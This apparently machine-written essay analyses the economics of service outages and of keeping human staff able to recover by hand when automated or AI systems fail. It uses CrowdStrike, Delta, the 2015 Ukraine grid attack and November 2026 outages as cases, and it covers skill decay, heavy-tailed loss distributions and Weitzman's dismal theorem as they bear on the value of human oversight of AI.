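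The 60% is a share of value, which may differ from the share of cases. A hospital that can treat only 60% of its patients will treat the most urgent first, so it may preserve far more than 60% of the value. But automation often raises the volume of work beyond what people could handle. If 50 employees can each settle 40 insurance claims a day and an AI system settles 20,000, the staff can settle only 10% of the claims by hand, however skilled they are.

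Staff who can run the service by hand also add value only if they do better than the next-best fallback. If standby software could run half of the service during the outage, staff who could run 60% in its place would add only $10m per outage, or $1m a year. But standby software helps only if it survives whatever stopped the main system.

The $6m a year saving goes to whoever bears the $20m daily loss. If, after refunds, the firm loses $5m a day and its customers lose $15m, the staff save the firm $1.5m a year and the customers $4.5m. Keeping the staff trained and available costs the firm $3m a year. Society would gain a net $3m a year from keeping them, but the firm would lose a net $1.5m, so it lets them go. That decision has an external cost of $4.5m a year, which falls on the customers. The firm would keep the staff only if it bore at least half of the daily loss.

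Many firms do bear large losses themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Downtime has become a $600 billion business problem*, the software company Splunk puts the average cost of downtime at $300m for each of the 2,000 companies in its study. Splunk sells tools for preventing downtime, so it benefits from a high estimate, but even $30m would be a strong reason to prepare.

### What a lost unit of service is worth

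The $20m a day is the hardest input to find. Electricity economists have worked on the same problem for decades. They estimate the "value of lost load", which is what a unit of undelivered electricity was worth to the people who would have used it. This value is much higher than the price of electricity, because a household that pays pennies to run a freezer can lose all the food in it in an outage.

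Surveys are one way to estimate the value of avoiding a power cut. London Economics (2013), in *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain*, gave households and small businesses pairs of imaginary power cuts that differed in length, timing and the payment attached, and asked which they preferred. Their choices imply how much money they would trade for an hour of power. For a weekday evening peak in winter, the average was £16,940 per megawatt-hour, roughly a hundred times the retail price.

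That figure is based on how much compensation people would want for a cut. When asked what they would pay to avoid one, they gave much lower answers. Such gaps are common in surveys of this kind, and which question is appropriate depends partly on whether customers have a right to the service.

The value also changes with the length of the power cut. *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers in the United States* (Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell, 2015) pooled surveys from American utilities. For households, the cost per undelivered kilowatt-hour fell from about $3.30 in a one-hour cut to $1.30 in a 16-hour one. The surveys are little help for cuts longer than a day or so, when the cost per kilowatt-hour may start rising again as medicines spoil and water pumps stop. A constant $20m a day could therefore be too high or too low.

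The other approach is to look at what people do. Bental and Ravid (1982), in *A Simple Method for Evaluating the Marginal Cost of Unsupplied Electricity*, estimated the cost of power cuts from firms' purchases of backup generators. If a generator costs $100 a year per kilowatt, fuel costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour and the firm expects ten hours of power cuts a year, then backup power costs $10.30 per kilowatt-hour. A firm that buys the generator must value the power at $10.30 or more, and a firm that could afford one but doesn't buy it probably values the power at less.

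What people spend on backup is better evidence of their losses than their answers to hypothetical questions, but it shows only the buyer's own loss. A shop buys a generator to protect its sales, so the purchase doesn't measure what others lose when the traffic lights outside fail. Likewise, what an AI provider spends on backup is evidence of its own loss. Its customers' loss has to be estimated from their choices, such as whether they pay extra for guaranteed uptime or keep a second supplier.

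### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

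Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct financial loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them suffered a loss, averaging around $44m each. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94bn, followed by banks at $1.15bn. Six airlines lost about $860m, or 0.46% of their annual revenue, while manufacturers lost $36m, or about 0.001% of theirs. Relative to revenue, the same faulty update therefore cost airlines more than 400 times as much as manufacturers, a difference that is lost in any estimate that applies one cost per hour to the whole economy.

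Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4bn, or $540m to $1.08bn. Insurance moves a loss from one company to another without reducing it, so the insured figure does not measure harm to society. The $5.4bn is also incomplete, since it leaves out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and patients and passengers. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, which gives it a reason to stress how much goes uninsured.

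American health systems turned to pen and paper during the CrowdStrike outage but still had to delay or cancel some procedures, according to VCPost's *Is Crowdstrike Paying for the $1BN Damages Caused by the Global Outage?* (2024). Nobody knows how much healthcare would have lost without paper, so its large loss doesn't show that paper was useless.

### Delta and its rivals

Airlines offer the nearest thing to a comparison, because the CrowdStrike outage hit several of them on the same day. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its own cost at $500m (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*). United cancelled nearly 1,500. Over the first weekend, Delta cancelled about 30% of its flights, United 12% and American 5%.

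If Delta had cancelled flights at United's rate, it would have avoided 60% of its cancellations and, at the same cost per flight, saved about $300m. Some of that saving may reflect other differences between the airlines rather than the value of a good recovery. Rogelberg cites analysts at Bernstein Research who mainly blame Delta's dependence on its hub in Atlanta, where stranded passengers piled up. Delta's planes also had more seats on average, so each cancellation left more people to rebook, and its mixed fleet made it harder to move passengers from one aircraft to another.

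Delta blamed a system that processes changes to flights and crews, according to *Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage* (Schlangenstein, 2024). With that system in trouble, the airline could not match its planes with its staff, and people could not do it by hand fast enough. This is closer to a shortage of recovery capacity. But the analysts found no sign that Delta had neglected technology, and its spending on items other than aircraft was slightly above the industry average. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta turned down or ignored their offers of help. Delta's lawyer replied that for the first 65 hours CrowdStrike only pointed the airline to a public website.

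The number of technicians may also have mattered. The outage hit 37,000 of Delta's computers. If each took 15 minutes to repair, the work would total 9,250 hours, or about six full shifts for 200 people and two for 600. Standby software might not have helped, because Delta's lawyer said that some of its backup systems also ran on Windows and CrowdStrike. These explanations could all be true at once, so the $300m is best read as the cost of everything that made Delta slower than United, and the part due to missing staff or skills could be small.

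Delta's $500m is also a poor measure of the loss to society. The airline later reported $380m in lost revenue, mainly refunds and compensation, and $170m in costs. Refunds move part of the passengers' loss to Delta. Some of the lost sales went to rivals, and JetBlue raised its revenue forecast partly because it had carried other airlines' stranded customers. The $500m also leaves out any passenger losses that Delta did not compensate. The disruption affected more than 1.3 million customers, and if each lost ten hours worth $30 an hour, the time alone was worth $390m.

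Nearly all of this was an external cost for CrowdStrike. Its lawyers said its contract capped any liability to Delta in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of the $500m. Regulators can make an airline that recovers badly bear some of the loss that falls on others. Southwest paid a $140m fine after its operations collapsed in December 2022 and stranded more than 2 million passengers, which comes to about $70 per passenger.

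### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attackers used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers at substations. They then wiped computers and damaged the devices that let control rooms send commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers again from the control rooms.

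Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power came back within about six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair, and the companies worked with reduced automation for months. Hand operation limited the loss by ending the power cut quickly and keeping the grid running while engineers replaced the equipment.

If each customer would have used half a kilowatt and the cut lasted three hours on average, about 340 megawatt-hours went undelivered. At an assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour, that is a loss of $3.4m. Assuming the companies would otherwise have needed two more days to repair the control systems before restoring power, recovering by hand avoided a further loss of roughly $54m. The saving would have been larger if the repairs had taken weeks.

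The crews succeeded partly because the attackers had opened switches rather than destroyed transformers, and partly because the switches still worked by hand. Zetter (2016) warned in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* that many American grid systems lack a manual backup. A firm that wants its staff to be able to take over has to keep equipment they can operate. For an AI service, that might mean an interface that lets a person open a case and decide it without the model.

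### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026 and did not fully recover until 14 November. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* reports that the fault cut off users in more than 70 countries and caused severe disruption for about 18 hours. Estimates of the cost soon differed by a factor of 70 or more.

The insurance industry gave the lowest estimates of losses from the Microsoft outage. According to Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, the risk-modelling firm CyberCube expected insured losses below $100m, with $350m as a cautious upper limit. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300m to $500m, and the insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700m.

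Economic losses are a different and much larger quantity. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that the Microsoft outage and other recent outages cost the United States more than $6bn. A summary of the same analysis in CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026) puts the worldwide loss from the Microsoft outage alone at about $7bn. It also gives a loss of $1.9bn for a nationwide halt to flights that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered on 13 November, and a combined loss of $6.1bn within the United States for the two events. The American part of the Microsoft loss would then be about $4.2bn.

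Microsoft also had losses. According to *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026), a Microsoft executive said the outage would reduce revenue by more than $200m, while CNBC estimated the loss at nearly $500m.

| Estimate for the Microsoft outage | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | under $100m | Insured losses worldwide |
| Morningstar DBRS | $300m to $500m | Insured losses worldwide |
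| Acrisure | $700m | Insured losses |
| Microsoft | over $200m | Microsoft's lost revenue |
| CNBC | nearly $500m | Microsoft's lost revenue |
| Anderson Economic Group | about $7bn | Losses of businesses and users worldwide |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from the difference between what insurers pay and what users lose. Many policies do not cover an accidental failure at an outside supplier, or cover it only after 8 to 12 hours. Morningstar DBRS expects businesses to bear much of the cost themselves, according to *Microsoft outage costs likely to stay with businesses* (Bolivar, 2026). Estimates of a $100m insured loss and a $7bn economic loss could therefore both be right.

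The insured estimates really do conflict, by a factor of seven, and it is also disputed whether users lost anything like $7bn. The outage affected about 420 million people, so $7bn is about $17 each, or half an hour's work at $33 an hour. If the average person lost only six minutes, the total would be $1.4bn. The economist Kevin Sylwester, quoted in SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), thought the overall effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day, and doubted that anyone would see it in the economic data six months later. An email that arrives a day late often costs nothing, but an airline cannot later sell seats that went empty during the outage.

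Recovery by hand also worked unusually well. CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* (2026) describes firms that turned to older ways of communicating, most of which said their core systems were still running, although trading and office work slowed in places. CyberCube said its estimate was low partly because it was easy to switch to other channels. An outage of the same length in a service with no such substitute would probably cost far more per user, so the $17 is a poor guide to the cost of losing an AI system that makes decisions.

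None of the November estimates measures the cost of weakened AI oversight. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and a later network change for its outage, and officials found nothing to connect it with the FAA's. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the FAA's first findings pointed to two sites, including a radio site where a contractor had been installing a router. A software bug at the bank Chase and a faulty internal update at Apple followed within days.

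Some people link the outages to AI. US Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations that were rushing to patch flaws found by AI tools. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that pressure to adopt AI has taught technology teams to value speed over stability. Both ideas are plausible, but neither person has shown that a missing human check caused any of these outages. The research director at the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, thought the timing was mostly coincidence. The company's data show that large outages have become rarer since about 2022, but don't cover their causes. Until an investigation finds otherwise, the share of the losses caused by weakened oversight of AI is unknown, and adding these billions to an estimate of its external cost would be a mistake.

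### How unused skill decays

Everyone knew how to use a telephone in November 2026 because they used one every day, but staff who have not done a job by hand for years may be much slower to take over. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of many experiments and found that after a year or more without practice, performance fell by about one standard deviation or more. It fell further on mental tasks than on physical ones.

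Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This is discouraging for services that AI runs, because nearly all of that work is mental.

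The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without AI, which the researchers compared with colonoscopies from before the change. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

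A drop of about a fifth within three months is surprisingly fast for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out. If so, a warning that the AI is off might restore their performance at once, while lost skill would take practice to rebuild. We can't tell from the study which happened. It also covers only doctors who kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so it is weak evidence about people who stop doing a task altogether.

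Newer staff may never learn to recover by hand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar software library. On a test afterwards, those who had been given the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment was small and measured learning over a single session. But if the same effect holds over a career, a firm will become less able to recover by hand as its older employees retire, even if staff numbers stay the same.

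Skill decay can remove most of the value in the $6m example. If the share of the service that staff can run by hand starts at 60% and falls by a fifth each year without practice, it averages 27% over ten years. The staff are then worth about $2.7m a year, less than the $3m it costs to keep them. Regular drills that held the share at 60% would be worth up to $3.3m a year. The rate of decay is invented, and to find a real one, most firms would have to switch off the automation for a day and see how much their staff can do.

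Practising recovery can itself cause an outage. Workday, which runs payroll and other staff systems for many employers, had an outage in the same week as Microsoft. Frank reports that it began with a problem in Workday's disaster-recovery environment, and Goldstein describes it as a disaster-recovery test. A firm can limit this risk by practising on a small part of the service, but it then learns less about how staff would cope with losing all of it.

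### When one firm's capacity helps others

Recovery capacity protects a firm's own customers first, but it can also protect people who have never dealt with the firm. Kerner (2026) points out in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that the November outage disrupted businesses beyond Microsoft's own customers. A company with working email could not email a supplier whose email was down. If the supplier had a staffed telephone line, the company that called it shared the benefit.

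The size of this benefit depends on whether firms can replace one another or depend on one another. JetBlue could carry Delta's passengers because it was still flying. If three firms can each serve a whole town, and each has an independent 50% chance of working by hand during a shared outage, the town has an 87.5% chance of keeping the service. Making one firm certain to work raises that to 100%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If the other two firms had no chance of working by hand, the same improvement would add 50 points. Among firms that can replace one another, the ability to recover by hand is therefore worth most when few others have it, and the last firm to give it up imposes the largest external cost.

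In a supply chain, each party's ability to recover by hand is worth more when the others can recover too. Goods leave a port only if customs, the cranes and the trucking company all work. If each has an independent 50% chance of managing by hand, the goods have a 12.5% chance of leaving. Making the cranes certain to work raises that to 25%. If customs and the trucking company were already certain to manage, the same improvement would raise it from 50% to 100%. The port has little reason to train its crane operators until the other two prepare as well, and each of them may be waiting for the same reason.

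Firms often rely on outside specialists for emergencies, which can make their combined capacity to recover much smaller than it looks. If 100 firms have contracts with the same repair company, and it can help five at a time, each firm's plan works when only that firm fails. But when all 100 fail together, 95 have to wait. A firm that keeps its own repair staff shortens the queue for the others, but its customers don't pay for that benefit, and it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

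## Why rare events dominate the total

In the recovery example, every outage lasted five days and cost $20m a day. Some real failures are thousands of times larger than others, and the largest few can cost more than all the rest combined. When that happens, an estimate of external cost depends mainly on events that have hardly ever occurred.

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are common enough to make up much of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

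P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α

where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. It sets how fast the probability falls as losses get larger, and a lower exponent means more extreme losses. With an exponent of 2, a loss above 100 is a hundred times rarer than a loss above 10. With an exponent of 1, it is only ten times rarer.

### Medians, means and caps

For an exponent α above 1, the mean is α ÷ (α − 1). At 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of a loss.

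| Tail exponent | Median | Mean with no cap | Share of total from the largest 1% | Mean if no loss can exceed 1,000 | Mean if no loss can exceed 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | infinite | undefined | 9 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | infinite | undefined | 16 | 145 |

When the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median changes little but the mean nearly quadruples. Two industries could therefore have very different expected losses even if their typical failures look almost the same.

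The mean becomes infinite because larger losses stop being rare enough to offset their size. With an exponent of 1, losses between 10 and 100 are ten times rarer than losses between 1 and 10, but also ten times larger, so each group adds 2.3 to the mean. Losses between 100 and 1,000 add another 2.3, and so on without end. With an exponent of 0.9, each group adds more than the one before, starting with 2.3, 2.9 and 3.7.

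Real losses are finite because the world's wealth is finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, still defend models with an infinite mean because they often fit the data better than models with a finite mean. They warn that adding a cap can give varying or even misleading results. If the smallest loss is $1m and the exponent is 0.9, the mean is $9m with a cap of $1bn and $27m with a cap of $1tn. Two analysts who agree on every recorded loss could produce estimates of the mean that differ threefold because they disagree about the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 0.7, their estimates would differ ninefold.

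The table assumes that losses above the cap cannot happen. If they can happen but count only up to the cap, as under an insurance policy with a limit, the means for an exponent of 0.9 become 11 and 31.

A heavy tail also changes which checks are worth most. Suppose the exponent is 0.9 and no loss can exceed 1 million. A reviewer who stops 60% of losses below 1,000 and none of the larger ones lowers the mean loss from 27 to about 21. An emergency stop that caps every loss at 1,000 lowers it to 11, even though it affects only about one loss in 500.

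### Why a short record usually gives too low an average

Suppose an analyst has a record of 100 losses from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, so the true mean is 11. Half of all such records contain no loss above 92. Those records average about 4, because losses above 92 contribute 7 of the 11 in the true mean. The other half average about 18, so the errors would cancel out over many records. But the analyst has only one record, and its average is much more likely to be too low than too high.

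Statistical checks on the record may not reveal that it lacks a disaster. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes how practitioners resample their claims, drawing repeatedly from the same data, to get a reliable estimate of the mean. Resampling cannot produce a loss larger than any in the record, so if the record lacks a disaster, the new samples will too.

At exponents of 1 or below, the average loss doesn't stabilize until the record is long enough to include losses near the cap. Until then, with an exponent of 0.7, a record ten times as long will typically have an average about 2.7 times as high. A rising average loss could therefore result from the longer record alone, without any increase in danger.

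### Exponents for bank and cyber losses

Researchers estimate the exponent from the largest losses in a dataset. The Hill method, which Chen and Wang describe, compares each large loss with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10m and the losses above it are $15m, $20m, $40m and $200m. Dividing each loss by $10m and taking natural logarithms gives 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00. Their average is 1.37, and the estimated exponent is 1 ÷ 1.37, or 0.73. If the largest loss had been $50m instead of $200m, the estimate would have been 0.98.

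Real studies use more than four losses, but seldom enough to show whether the mean is finite. With 100 losses above the threshold, an estimated exponent of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.1, which includes both finite and infinite means. The estimate also depends on the threshold. Analysts often use the largest 1% to 5% of losses and look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate stays steady. Chen and Wang show such a range for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, with an exponent of about 0.85, but mention AT&T stock data with no such range.

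The other standard method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold. The distribution's shape parameter, ξ (xi), is 1 divided by the tail exponent, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

The best-known estimates for bank operational losses come from Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of data collected by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. According to Chen and Wang, the exponents for eight lines of banking business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so at the 95% level. These results make an infinite mean plausible for most lines of business but don't establish it.

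Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined what such data mean for a bank's risk management, including for diversification, the idea that combining many separate risks makes the total safer. Suppose two firms with independent losses agree to split every loss equally. With an exponent of 1.5, each firm's chance of bearing a loss above a given very large size falls by about 29%. With an exponent of 0.7, it rises by about 23%. Splitting halves each firm's share of a loss but doubles the number of losses it shares in, and the doubling matters more when the exponent is below 1. A low enough cap on the size of losses would make sharing useful again.

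Newer evidence from banks is similar and also imprecise. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) fitted several distributions to operational losses at the Italian bank UniCredit. The estimated shape parameter suggested a very heavy tail, but its confidence intervals were wide. One of the models appeared to overestimate the bank's extreme losses, so estimates of such losses can depend on the choice of model as well as the exponent.

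Cyber losses seem to have tails at least as heavy. Chen and Wang cite two studies by Eling and colleagues that estimate the exponent at between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the Hill method to losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 and found mostly exponents below 1, regardless of business sector or type of risk. Small cyber losses are easy to keep quiet, so a database may miss more of them than large ones, which could make the tail look heavier than it is.

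Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to get around the shortage of very large events. They started with an existing list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1bn. They then used a language model to find smaller events of the same kind, the "kittens", in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They estimated what these cost from the number of victims, using known catastrophes to convert victims into dollars. The small events fitted the same pattern as the large ones, and a power law, the type of tail a Pareto distribution has, was statistically plausible.

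In Henderson and colleagues' data, events became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which implies an exponent of about 0.70 to 0.85. Events ten times larger therefore cost 1.4 to 2 times as much in total as the smaller ones. They extrapolate that an event 100 times larger than the biggest of 2020 to 2024 would occur about once every 206 years and cost $100bn to $250bn. That averages $0.5bn to $1.2bn a year, although such an event may never have happened.

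The extrapolation covers a period almost seven times as long as the catastrophe list, and its result depends heavily on the starting figure. It implies that the biggest event of 2020 to 2024 cost $1bn to $2.5bn. But Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost large American companies alone $5.4bn, and 100 times that is $540bn. The two sources may define an event or its cost differently, but any error in the starting figure carries through to the extrapolated one.

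No dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit better overall in its examples but acknowledges that nobody can be sure such a model generated the data. True exponents of 1.05 and 0.95 would produce nearly identical records. With a cap of 1,000, their means would also be similar, at about 6.1 and 7.8, so in practice it matters little whether the exponent is above or below 1.

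### Carrying the exponents over to AI

All of these estimates come from older technology or from risks in which AI played an unknown part. The most direct reason to apply them to AI is that many AI failures belong to the same categories. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank records an operational loss. The bank might also lose more to fraud when criminals use AI, and it would record those losses the same way.

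Firm size is another reason, and it doesn't depend on the technology. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. If an AI failure usually costs some percentage of a firm's revenue, losses across all firms will have about the same exponent, because a few firms are enormous. This argument applies to total losses across the economy but not to the marginal external cost of one firm. That firm's size is known, so the relevant losses are those at firms of similar size, and the tail of those losses may be much lighter.

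Shared suppliers could make the tail heavier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models. In the 100-firm example, outsiders' losses grew with the square of the number of firms that failed. If the number of firms hit by an incident had a tail exponent of 1.5, squaring it would give outsiders' losses an exponent of 0.75. The number of firms hit could therefore have a finite mean while outsiders' losses, if uncapped, had an infinite one.

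Old exponents may not be reliable because AI is changing quickly. Trout and colleagues argue that models based on past claims will lag behind the technology. They also see signs that the tails of the distribution of AI losses are getting thicker, citing worst incidents that have become more serious, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

However, wider use would be expected to bring worse incidents even if the distribution of losses stayed the same. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled and the exponent was 1.1, the largest loss would typically be about 3.5 times as large. To show that the tail had become heavier, researchers would need to find that large incidents had grown as a share of all incidents. McLemore and Mihov found more severe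 losses at banks with more AI staff, but this doesn't show whether the tail is heavier either, because all losses could grow by a quarter without any change in the exponent.

A range of exponents from perhaps 0.7 to 1.5 is a reasonable assumption for AI losses until there are enough incidents to measure the exponent directly. A single exponent from cyber insurance would give false precision. The range describes only losses to firms, and losses to outsiders could have a different exponent.

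### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If the expected loss can be infinite, it might seem that preventing a catastrophe is worth any price. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His "dismal theorem" has four premises:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
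2. A catastrophe could push consumption arbitrarily close to zero.
3. People don't know how widely outcomes can vary and have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
4. Their prior knowledge does not rule out a very large spread.

The last two premises produce the heavy tail. If future growth followed a bell curve with a known spread, extreme falls in consumption would be so unlikely that they would add little to the expected harm. But people who estimate the spread must allow for the chance that it is larger than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a similar curve with heavier tails. More observations make the tails lighter, but with any finite number they stay heavier than the bell curve's.

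Together with the heavy tail, the other two premises imply an infinite value. As the catastrophe gets worse, its probability falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so people today would give up any amount to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman's infinity concerns human welfare, whereas the one in the Pareto table concerns money and appears only at exponents of 1 or below. His appears at any exponent because his heavy tail applies to the logarithm of consumption.

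Weitzman keeps the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He bases it on a number he calls λ (lambda), which measures how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of catastrophe. For the risk of one person's death, he takes λ to be about 100 times yearly consumption. For the end of civilisation he suggests a much larger number, such as 1,000. With his assumptions about risk aversion, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe with probability p is

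share = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%, the answer is 83% of consumption if λ is 1,000 and 33% if λ is 100. Both are finite, but choosing between them depends on λ, which nobody has a good way to measure.

Another climate economist, William Nordhaus, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which don't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed his objections in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). To challenge the first premise, he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10tn. If the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay the $10tn however small the chance of a collision, even if the probability has a million zeros after the decimal point. But real societies accept tiny risks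 when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have heavy enough tails for the theorem to apply. In his simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 plus the tail exponent. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and estimated an exponent of about 4.2. (This exponent describes the ratio of output before a disaster to output after it, so it is not comparable with the exponents for bank losses.) He thought people are normally less risk-averse than the theorem would require.

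The margin is smaller for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate drops to about 2.4, so risk aversion of 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010) reports from the economic literature in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. The estimate of 2.4 is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Past disasters also happened while the rest of the world could trade and send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a global disaster.

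In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already conceded that nobody would really pay 100% of output, but he replied that any method of limiting the tail gives an answer that depends on its details. He recommended that economists show how their results change under many assumptions about extremes. Pindyck agrees that extremes matter but finds that once the value of consumption has an upper limit, a heavy tail doesn't always justify more spending. In some of his examples, a thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely.

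Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up disagreeing less than the theorem's name suggests. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis, and Weitzman never proposed abandoning it. Weitzman seems right that the cap can largely determine the answer, and Nordhaus seems right that an infinite answer comes from an unrealistic assumption about near-zero consumption.

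### Is human oversight worth any price?

Applied to AI, the argument would be that weaker oversight might lead to an unlimited catastrophe, so any check that makes it less likely is worth any price. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among nightmare scenarios, although he thought climate change was more worrying.

The conclusion fails even for that scenario, because people can't pay more than they have. With a λ of 1,000, removing a one-in-a-million chance of the end of civilisation would be worth about 0.1% of everyone's consumption. That amount is huge but limited, and it could justify a great deal of oversight of the most powerful AI systems.

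Most uses of AI are far from this case. Weitzman says heavy tails matter less when a risk affects only a small part of a society's assets. If an automated claims system causes a $10bn loss spread over 300 million people, each loses about $33. That barely changes how much another dollar is worth to them, so the first premise has almost no effect. If the same loss falls on a few thousand people, it could ruin them, and a simple total in dollars would understate the harm.

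The check also has to reduce the chance or size of the catastrophe. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem includes a catastrophe but no policies. If no asteroid programme could stop the very largest asteroids, their danger would add nothing to the value of the programme. A clerk who reviews insurance payments may prevent many errors but have no influence over a disaster at the AI model's supplier. The attributable share for that disaster is zero, so multiplying it by a very large loss still gives zero.

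The same argument can support the opposite policy. Processes run by people can cause disasters too, and an AI system might prevent some of them by detecting a fault or an attack sooner. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the human check, comparing the two doesn't show which is better. Pindyck raises a related problem. If society would pay 10% of its output to avoid each of 12 catastrophes, the total bill would be 120% of output. Society therefore has to weigh spending on human oversight against spending on preventing pandemics and wars.

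### Quantiles, stated caps and break-even chances

Some measures, such as quantiles, still work when the mean is infinite or unreliable. The 99% quantile is the loss that 99% of losses don't exceed. With an exponent of 0.9, it is 167 times the smallest loss, whether the cap is a thousand or a million. A firm can use this to decide how much cash or insurance it needs to cover all but the worst 1% of failures.

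Quantile estimates become less reliable further into the tail. According to *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026), small changes in the shape parameter produce large changes in the estimate at the 99.9% level and beyond. For example, 99.9% of losses are below about 2,150 when the exponent is 0.9, but below about 5,600 when it is 0.8. A quantile also doesn't measure how large the losses above it are, so a government can't use it in place of the expected loss to set a tax equal to the external cost.

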